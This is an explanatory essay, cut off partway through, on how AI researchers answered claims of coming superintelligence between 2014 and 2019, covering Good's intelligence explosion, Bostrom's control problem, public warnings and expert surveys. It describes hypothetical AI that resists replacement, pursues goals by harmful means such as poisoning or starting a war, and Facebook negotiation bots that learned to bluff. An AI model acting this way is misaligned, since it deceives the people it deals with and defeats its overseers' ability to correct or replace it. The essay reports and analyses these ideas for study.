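# How AI researchers and engineers responded to claims of coming superintelligence, 2014–2019

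## Who said superintelligence was coming, and what they meant

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human being. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have speculated about it since the 1950s, but it became widely debated in public only in 2014, when a philosopher's book on the subject became a best-seller and several famous people, most of them not AI researchers, warned that such machines could end humanity. Others named the decade in which they expected the machines to arrive. Over the next five years, people who built AI systems for a living responded in essays, surveys, dated predictions and quarrels on social media, though the two sides were often talking about different things.

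The usual definition comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He had earlier written of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, a wording that survey researchers later adopted. Both versions require ability across many fields, so a chess program that no human can beat is not a superintelligence if it can only play chess. The definition doesn't specify how the intellect works or whether it is conscious.

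Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding than superintelligence. It means a machine able to do most intellectual tasks that a human can, though speakers differed over what this required, and some used the term for anything that seemed human-like. Survey researchers wanted a term their respondents could judge, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In the surveys Bostrom reports, this meant a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Later surveys used a stricter definition.

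### Good's argument

The worry is as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), himself an AI researcher, traces it to Alan Turing, who remarked in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, and that even if we could switch it off at strategic moments we should feel greatly humbled. The argument that later writers relied on came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

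1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines could design better ones again, and so on. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

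The process in the third step was later named recursive self-improvement. The argument is conditional on someone building the first such machine, and does not show that anyone can. It also assumes, though Good did not say so, that the improvements do not shrink. If each gain is harder to achieve than the last, progress could level off, leaving machines somewhat better than their designers without any explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date.

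In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat restores what people tend to leave out when they quote Good. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. In 1998, he still expected the machines to take over, but he wrote in a biographical note for an award that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

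### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book turned Good's three steps into some three hundred pages and, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted with some surprise, a best-seller. He considers several routes to superintelligence, among them copying a human brain in software and breeding cleverer people, and judges AI the most plausible. He then asks how fast a machine would go from human level to far beyond it, and offers a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the "optimization power" *O* that goes into improving it (roughly, skilled effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" *R* (how hard it is to improve further):

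*dI/dt = O / R*

*O* rises slowly while humans do the improving. After a crossover point, the system does most of the improving itself, and *O* rises with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows by the same amount each year and there is no explosion. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends heavily on *R*, which nobody knew how to measure.

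*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an admiring review, collects some of the doubts. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that more effort speeds up a technology's progress, using funding as a proxy for effort, and found surprisingly little. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. He could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world. Bostrom concedes that the takeoff might be slow.

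Bostrom's case for danger rests on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means: staying in existence, keeping their goals intact, becoming cleverer and acquiring resources. A superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal could therefore destroy people without malice. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined a machine, told to keep humans safe and happy, that puts everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom calls preventing such outcomes the control problem. He thinks humanity would probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence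 would stop anyone from replacing it.

Bostrom writes in his preface that his argument does not assume we are "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence". He thinks superintelligence is somewhat likely to arrive this century, but adds that we do not know for sure. He reports a set of expert surveys whose combined median answers gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The samples were small and, as he admits, not necessarily representative. Bostrom, who wrote the period's most influential warning, expects HLMI somewhat later than these experts did. He thinks they were too confident it would come, and would put the chance that it does not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, above 10%.

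### Four questions in one

Many of the exchanges that followed went astray because one person made a claim about danger and another replied about dates. At least four questions were in play:

- **Possibility:** can anyone build a superintelligent machine?
- **Timing:** if so, when?
- **Takeoff:** how soon would it follow human-level AI?
- **Danger:** would it harm people?

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already made three separate claims, each with its own evidence: the arrival of human-level AI this century, an intelligence explosion afterwards, and the dangers of that explosion. Both worked at the organisation that soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

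The standard argument is that evolution has produced general intelligence at least once, so engineers should be able to do it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec concluded in 1976 that they would do so soon. Bostrom disagrees because evolution's success only puts an upper limit on how hard the problem can be, and that limit may be far beyond what engineers can manage. Some philosophers objected that computers cannot be conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon consider this irrelevant because a chess program wins games without any inner life, and a more general machine could rearrange the world without one too.

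A person can answer the other questions in almost any combination, as one of Bostrom's surveys shows. It polled the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050. They gave superintelligence a 5% chance of following within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, reports that the scientists, on average, gave an 8% probability to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and 40% to an outcome "on balance good". Bostrom expected HLMI later than they did and superintelligence sooner after it. He also thought extreme outcomes, good and bad, were more likely than middling ones.

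Readers nonetheless conflated the questions. In a 2014 review of the book, the philosopher John Searle took Bostrom to be saying that intelligent computers would arrive soon. MIRI replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle had Bostrom's position exactly backwards. MIRI was not neutral, since its whole research programme rested on the same worry, but the book's preface supports its reading on this point.

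MIRI argued that AGI was already worth worrying about, even if it might be a century away, because making it safe may take longer than building it. If AGI were 200 years away and *safe* AGI were 250 years away, the long wait for AGI would be little comfort. This is a fair point, but it assumes that people can do useful safety research long before they know what the machine will look like, and a sceptic need not accept that.

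### The public claims

Before 2014 the best-known forecaster of superintelligence was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power. In a passage of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) quoted by MIRI, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that a judge takes it for a human, around 2029. He expected the "singularity", in which human intelligence multiplies by billions, in the mid-2040s, and elsewhere in the book he gives the date as 2045. His claim was about timing, and it implied a takeoff of about fifteen years between the two events. Kurzweil acknowledged risks but mostly looked forward to the singularity.

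Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made several different claims about the danger of AI between August and November 2014. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he called it humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years*. Neither statement gave a date. In November a comment by Musk appeared briefly on Edge, a website where scientists publish essays. It put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most", and said he did not mean narrow AI. According to IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he wrote the comment but said he had intended it for a private email to Edge's founder. The longer text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum post,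 makes it fairly clear that he meant superintelligence, since he describes AI companies hoping to keep bad "digital superintelligences" from escaping into the internet.

Musk was claiming that AI was dangerous and that the danger was near. As evidence, he said that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in January 2014, had no idea how fast things were moving. Readers had no way to check this. His prediction, whose ten-year limit passed in November 2024, is also hard to score because "something seriously dangerous" could mean almost anything.

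The physicist Stephen Hawking warned only of takeoff and danger, and gave no date. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* records that, when asked about the new software he used to speak, he said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Rappler carried a fuller version of his answer, from the interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. In it he went on to say that such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

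Bill Gates also voiced concern on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him in a question-and-answer session how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. He expected that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he said, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk, although he put the danger much further off than Musk did. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) put Gates, Musk and Hawking in an "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team", and much of the press likewise treated the three as making the same claim.

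Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, held views closer to Kurzweil's. In February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that a single computer would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. He said this belief was why he was hurrying to raise money, and he was then raising a fund of roughly $100 billion to invest in that future. He saw some risk of misuse but expected the machines to be partners to people. His claim was mainly about timing. Of the five, only Musk had said the danger would arrive within ten years.

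### What AI could do at the time

The systems that prompted this discussion were impressive but narrow. Most used deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple connected units adjusts the connections based on examples. In 2012 such a network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Two years earlier, Bostrom had guessed that a program might beat the world champion in about a decade if progress continued at its recent pace. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days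 it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. In February 2019 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, presented GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for a few paragraphs before it repeated itself or drifted off the subject.

No AI system of the period worked across fields. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, contrasts programs limited to one field with an ordinary person, who can talk about almost any topic, often in two languages, play various games, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away. AlphaGo Zero, for example, could not describe a photograph, and GPT-2 could not play Go, though it could write a paragraph about the game.

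## Researchers answer Musk, Hawking and Gates, 2014–2017

AI researchers began to answer these warnings in print within a week of Hawking's BBC interview. Reporters sought them out because Musk, Hawking and Gates had never worked as AI researchers. The researchers made several arguments that addressed different questions, and some of them had also signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI under human direction. Much of the press nevertheless treated their replies as a single verdict that the people who knew the field weren't worried.

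### The first replies

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, replied with an essay in December 2014. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives extracts from it. He argued that the frightening picture of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a clever enough machine will form goals and a will of its own. A calculator never starts making its own calculations, and he thought that better software wouldn't either. He suspected that people confuse intelligence with autonomy because they are afraid of becoming irrelevant. In a later lecture, he gave the example of AlphaGo, which plays Go like a savant but doesn't know that it has won.

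The calculator comparison is about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and if it holds, it holds whenever superintelligence arrives. But in Bostrom's scenarios people supply the goal, and the danger lies in the means. A reader commenting on *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex blog post of May 2015, imagined a program that screens phone calls. Its owner tells it to put his wife through as fast as possible, and a year later lets it manage his bank account. The program works out that a private fibre-optic line from home to office would save her a hundredth of a second. It also notices that a car salesman keeps tying up the phone. It has sent wine to clients before and has read about poison, and the story implies that it could send the salesman poisoned wine. The program has no will of its own, but it can choose among many ways to carry out its instruction. The calculator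 comparison doesn't cover such a case, because a calculator never makes that kind of choice.

Etzioni also wrote that programs in 2014 could not read an elementary-school textbook or pass a science test for nine-year-olds, and that what comes easily to a child would stay extremely hard for software for many years. Programs have long since passed such tests. Finally, he argued that if fear led governments to hold AI back, people could lose advances that save lives. Etzioni had already co-written a widely read paper on the safety of software agents in 1994, though it didn't deal with superintelligence.

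In the same week of January 2015, Eric Horvitz, who headed Microsoft's main research laboratory, and Gates, the company's co-founder, took opposite sides on the danger of AI. BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quotes Horvitz as saying of the prospect of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He thought AI systems might one day be conscious, but he expected researchers to be very proactive about how they put them to use. Because his forecast relied on people taking precautions, concern about the danger may be part of the reason if it proves right. Horvitz seems to have recognized this. In an NPR interview, he compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, then said that even a small chance of such scenarios justified spending time and effort on them.

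The best-remembered reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, founded the Google Brain project, and become chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 he told the news site Fusion, in an interview that survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people may settle Mars in a few hundred years, and settlers may die because the settlements become crowded and polluted, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Evil AI might likewise come in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he didn't know. He was much more worried about machines displacing workers faster than industrialisation had.

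Ng's evidence came from machine translation. Translation programs had processed practically all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn by a very different method, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. The first inference is sound, but the second is weaker, because an inefficient method could still reach human level, and machine translation has since improved enormously with programs trained on even more text.

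With the Mars comparison, Ng argued that superintelligence was far off and that nobody could usefully prepare for something so remote. Both claims depend on the speed of takeoff, which he did not address. A Martian colony would fill up over generations while its inhabitants watched. An intelligence explosion might give no such warning, in which case people would have to prepare before the danger was visible. A year later, Ng gave a San Francisco conference a shorter version, which Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Without his reasons, the line sounds like a denial that the problem exists.

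Ng offered a different argument in December 2015 at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a symposium that Krakovna helped to organise, where Ng changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He said that even superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, can't predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, replied that in that case nobody could rule out general AI within twenty years. Shanahan was right, and his point also counts against Ng's own forecast of "hundreds of years". Ng added that long-term safety research wasn't his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it, a milder view than calling it unproductive.

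Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, said in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (Popular Science, March 2015) that people in his field worried about fear-mongering, which he said confused the public and could drive away investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed in an extreme danger to humanity might target researchers. These concerns answer none of the four questions. A warning can frighten off investors and still be true, and researchers who need investors and students are not disinterested judges of it. But Bengio was right that alarm does harm, and his fear for researchers' safety was a serious reason to want careful language.

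Bengio discussed takeoff a year later in an interview with Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, and was the only one of the four to address it directly. Asked whether AI might start improving itself and slip out of control, he said that nobody builds AI that way, and that learning programs improve very slowly, through millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. That was a fair description of the systems of 2016, but Good had in mind a machine that designs other machines, which is different from a program that gets better at labelling photographs. Bengio also said that the field was still far from a machine that could read a paragraph and reasonably answer any question about it, as a person would. Language models can now roughly do this. He did think that people should discuss the consequences of AI, and was more concerned about military uses, manipulative advertising and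 lost jobs than about runaway self-improvement.

### The open letter and Alexander's list

In the spring of 2015 Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers, collected remarks by Etzioni, Ng and others in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*. In one of them, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, took seriously the chance that trading algorithms might crash the economy or that an overreacting power grid might cut off electricity. But he thought that computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" was unrealistic. Naam himself argued that nobody has a reason to build a self-driving car with opinions, which might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. Ng said that most people he talked to saw no path to sentience. Naam and Ng were both answering a claim about conscious machines, which Bostrom's argument doesn't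 require.

Two of the people Naam quoted, Etzioni and Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, had signed a public letter that January alongside Musk and Hawking, which Naam did not mention. The letter came out of a conference held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Four days later, Musk gave $10 million for research grants along the lines of the letter, as Stop Killer Robots reported. The institute's page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives a total of over 8,000 signatures. The prominent signatories it lists include Bengio, Horvitz, Geoffrey Hinton, the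 founders of DeepMind, the presidents of the main AI societies, and Bostrom, but not Ng.

The signatories asked researchers to study how to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as capable, because AI research was progressing steadily and its effects on society would probably grow. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached document listed research topics, from law and economics to computer security and the mathematical verification of programs. The letter contains no other forecast and never mentions superintelligence or extinction. Someone who thought Musk's fears absurd could still sign it out of concern about self-driving cars. The signatures therefore show that leading researchers thought safety a proper subject for their field, but are weak evidence of how dangerous any of them thought AI was. Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015)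 reprinted the letter in *AI Magazine* under ten names, all of people who worked in AI.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, complained that articles like Naam's quoted "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers". In May 2015 he published his own list, limited to prominent AI researchers with several strong statements on record about a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligent AI. He named ten people besides Turing and Good.

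| Researcher | Position | What he had said | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; co-author of the standard textbook | Capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending" problems | Danger |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Machines will inevitably design better versions of themselves, which would be incredibly dangerous; nobody can say when | Possibility, takeoff, danger |
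| Hans Moravec | formerly Carnegie Mellon | Human level by 2040, beyond it by 2050, and welcome | Timing |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s, with practical risks after that | Timing, danger |
| Steve Omohundro | formerly University of Illinois | Advanced AI will probably develop drives that people must understand to stay safe | Danger |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | The step from human level to superintelligence could be very rapid, and is a threat and an opportunity | Takeoff, danger |
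| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | An explosion in speed may come this century, but not necessarily one in intelligence | Takeoff |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | University of Lugano | If trends continue, an intelligence explosion within a few decades | Timing, takeoff |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | A significant chance of human-level AI in our lifetimes, and it will not be under our control | Timing, danger |
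| Andrew Davison | Imperial College London | Superhuman AI perhaps in 20–30 years; he was not a "super-optimist" | Timing |

Alexander's list disproves the claim that no genuine AI researcher took superintelligence seriously. Sutton had co-written the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, and Legg helped to run one of the leading laboratories. But Alexander and Naam had both chosen people because they supported their point, so neither list shows what share of the field held either view. Some of Alexander's evidence is also weak, since he relied on Amazon's descriptions of Moravec's and Shanahan's books, and one of his references for Sutton is a book by the television host Glenn Beck. Moravec expected superintelligence but looked forward to it, so he is hardly an example of a researcher who feared it. A commenter added that optimists about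 life on Mars are more likely to become astronomers, and that believers in superintelligence may be drawn to AI in the same way.

Alexander worried that his list would make the field look bitterly divided, and he argued that it wasn't. As he read them, both sceptics and believers wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work, and neither camp wanted anyone to panic or ban AI research. He wrote that they differed over when to start preparing, not over when human-level AI would arrive. His strongest example was LeCun, who had said that the singularity was so far off that people could write science fiction about it. But LeCun had also said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for precautions and ethics panels, like those biologists had set up before genetic engineering came into wide use. A Popular Science article scornful of Gates also reported that LeCun found Musk's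 comparison with nuclear weapons exaggerated but said people had misinterpreted it.

Alexander's account describes well what the two camps wanted done in 2015. The open letter supports it, and so does the NIPS symposium that December, where Ng endorsed safety research and Legg called AI safety both overblown and underemphasised, because the risks were less imminent than the media made out but the research problems deserved more effort. But the account does not accurately describe what people believed. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, while Ng talked of hundreds or thousands of years. Horvitz did not expect people to lose control of AI, but Sutton was sure that they would. Etzioni rejected the mechanism that the believers feared, whatever the timeline. Alexander himself acknowledged serious differences about how quickly to act, which depended mostly on whether a "hard takeoff",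 too fast for people to respond to, was likely.

The agreement was also easy to reach because the request was so small, and it didn't last. Alexander had written that both sides thought a ban on AI research would be idiotic, but in September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 130,000 people have signed the statement.

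### Musk, Zuckerberg and the Facebook chatbots

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", and called for regulation soon. He illustrated this with a scenario much like one he had given in a Werner Herzog documentary. *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) describes it. An investor tells an AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in defence companies and starts a war. This was a better argument than talk of demons. The investor supplies the goal, so Etzioni's objection about autonomy doesn't apply. But the argument is only about danger, and doesn't explain how or when an AI could acquire the power to start wars.

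Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered during a live broadcast on 23 July. He said he didn't understand naysayers who tried to "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He also listed ways AI would improve lives. Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited". Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that when a reader asked for strong arguments in a well-written essay, Musk promised a film. That evening Zuckerberg published a post about the benefits of AI and mentioned a prize a Facebook paper had just won at a computer vision conference.

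Musk and Zuckerberg did not engage with each other's reasons. Zuckerberg, like Bengio in 2015, criticized the effects of alarm, and AI's potential benefits in medicine have no bearing on whether it could also escape control. Musk replied by questioning Zuckerberg's expertise, as journalists had been questioning his own for two and a half years.

Researchers mostly sided with Zuckerberg. Pedro Domingos, who taught machine learning at the University of Washington, told Wired that many of them had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers, apparently without effect. Ryan Calo, who worked on robotics policy there, thought it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when someone had already died in a self-driving car that Musk's company built. His comment appears in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*.

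Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who had signed the 2015 letter, called Musk alarmist in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Most of the 300 leading AI researchers he had recently surveyed expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years, and he thought safety researchers would have found the safeguards by then. But he agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating AI at once, because of the "stupid AI" already in use: biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and systems that erode privacy. Walsh's optimism about the long run, like Horvitz's, depends on other people continuing to work on a problem that he says needs no immediate attention.

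Within a week the press had a story that seemed to prove Musk right. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", according to Fortune (2026). The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Many reports implied that Facebook's engineers had shut the chatbots down out of fear.

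Mike Lewis, Dhruv Batra and three colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory had trained chatbots to negotiate. The training rewarded the bots for good deals but not for keeping to English, and when two bots bargained, their messages drifted into a shorthand that people couldn't follow. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with humans, so they changed the settings and carried on. A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK (*Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*) that the private language wasn't what the team had set out to study and was interfering with the experiment. The bots were a research project, and no Facebook user had ever encountered one. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) points out that other researchers had seen programs develop private codes before. Batra attacked the coverage in a Facebook post on 31 July, but by then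 the story had spread worldwide. In early 2026, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, caused similar alarm, he told Fortune that he saw clear parallels.

The result most relevant to the dispute was missing from the headlines. According to the research paper, as quoted by Netimperative, the bots had learned to feign interest in an object they didn't want, so that they could give it up later and appear to compromise. People who negotiated with the bots couldn't tell that they were dealing with a machine. Nobody had programmed the bots to bluff; they learned to do it because it led to better deals, which is a small, harmless case of what Bostrom had described. This isn't evidence that superintelligence was near, but it does suggest that Etzioni's comparison to a calculator was a poor fit even for the chatbots of 2017.

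### Who counts as an expert

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019) studied how Musk, Hawking and others came to be treated as authorities on AI. The paper draws on the academic study of expertise and is about "expanding experts", people with undeniable standing in one field who speak about another. Its chronology of events from 2014 to 2018 follows their public statements from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos finds that the statements influenced those documents while AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommends bringing more AI experts into policymaking. The paper also calls for research into the networks that link these commentators with the institutes studying future risks.

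A chronology of this kind can show that a politician's report echoed Hawking. It can't as easily show that the report would have read differently without him, since Russell and others in the field were raising similar concerns. The finding that AI experts were absent also needs qualifying. They had organised, signed and reprinted the open letter of 2015, and newspapers quoted them constantly, though usually as the people who disagreed. Galanos's case is stronger on attention, because Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race reached far more people than anything Russell wrote.

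None of this settles whether the warnings were correct. A person without AI training can make a sound argument, and to refute any argument critics have to find a fault in it, whoever makes it. In the comments under his list, Alexander wrote that some people dismissed outsiders who warned about superintelligence as ignorant and AI researchers who gave the same warning as biased. Anyone who does both, he wrote, has ruled out ever trusting anyone. A reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically possible, but the warnings would then have to be judged on their arguments alone.

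The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that experts can also misjudge risk. Price co-founded the Cambridge centre, so he was not a neutral party. He writes that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that well-qualified commentators on AI overlook this rule. Knowing how to build a translation program helps a person estimate how far off human-level AI is, but not decide what chance of extinction is small enough to ignore.

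How much expertise matters therefore depends on the claim. Hawking's warning was in substance Good's argument, which anyone can inspect, so his lack of training in AI is no objection to it. But when Musk put a date on his warning in November 2014, he was asking readers to trust him as an insider at companies like DeepMind, and the word of people who worked there is fair evidence against him. That evidence was less reassuring than the press suggested. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought the media exaggerated how imminent the risks were, but his own date for human-level AI was much closer to Musk's than to Ng's.

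## The 2016 dispute over a survey of AAAI fellows

Naam and Alexander had picked which researchers to quote. Bostrom had surveyed researchers instead, but Etzioni thought he had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 Etzioni surveyed the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main societies. He asked only when they thought superintelligence would arrive, not whether they considered it a threat. He published the answers that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

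### The survey Bostrom used

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the earlier survey in full. Between late 2012 and the middle of 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a fellow philosopher, wrote to about 550 people in four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often critical of large claims
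- people at two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012, most of them technical researchers who wanted the field to return to general intelligence
- members of the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and mostly did technical work

Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and gave the years by which they thought HLMI (a machine as good as a typical human at most professions) would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability, or ticked "never". They then assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the probability that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. Finally, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely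 bad (existential catastrophe)".

The table gives median answers on dates and takeoff, and the average probability for the two bad outcomes added together.

| Group | Replies | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | HLMI, 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
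| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so they strongly affect the combined figures. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, so attendees knew who was asking. The most-cited authors' date for a 50% chance of HLMI was ten years later than the whole sample's, and they put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five, compared with the "one in three" in the paper's abstract. *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, gives the most-cited authors the same medians as the whole sample, so readers can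 easily miss the difference in dates.

The medians are also easy to misread. One participant in *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, repeated the claim that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level machines within ten years. Another replied that the survey had found that half of them gave such machines a 10% chance by 2022. The 10% column in the table supports only the second statement. For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", which Müller and Bostrom left out of the averages. Counting those answers as later than any date would push the median past 2075.

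People who didn't answer the survey may have differed from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Two of the three were in the group of most-cited authors, and they expected HLMI earlier than that group did as a whole. Their answers don't support the suspicion that sceptics had stayed away, but two people are too few to rule it out.

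### Etzioni's question

Etzioni had good reason to want another sample. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) also questioned the earlier one, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by citation count and that people who choose to work on AGI are likely to expect it early.

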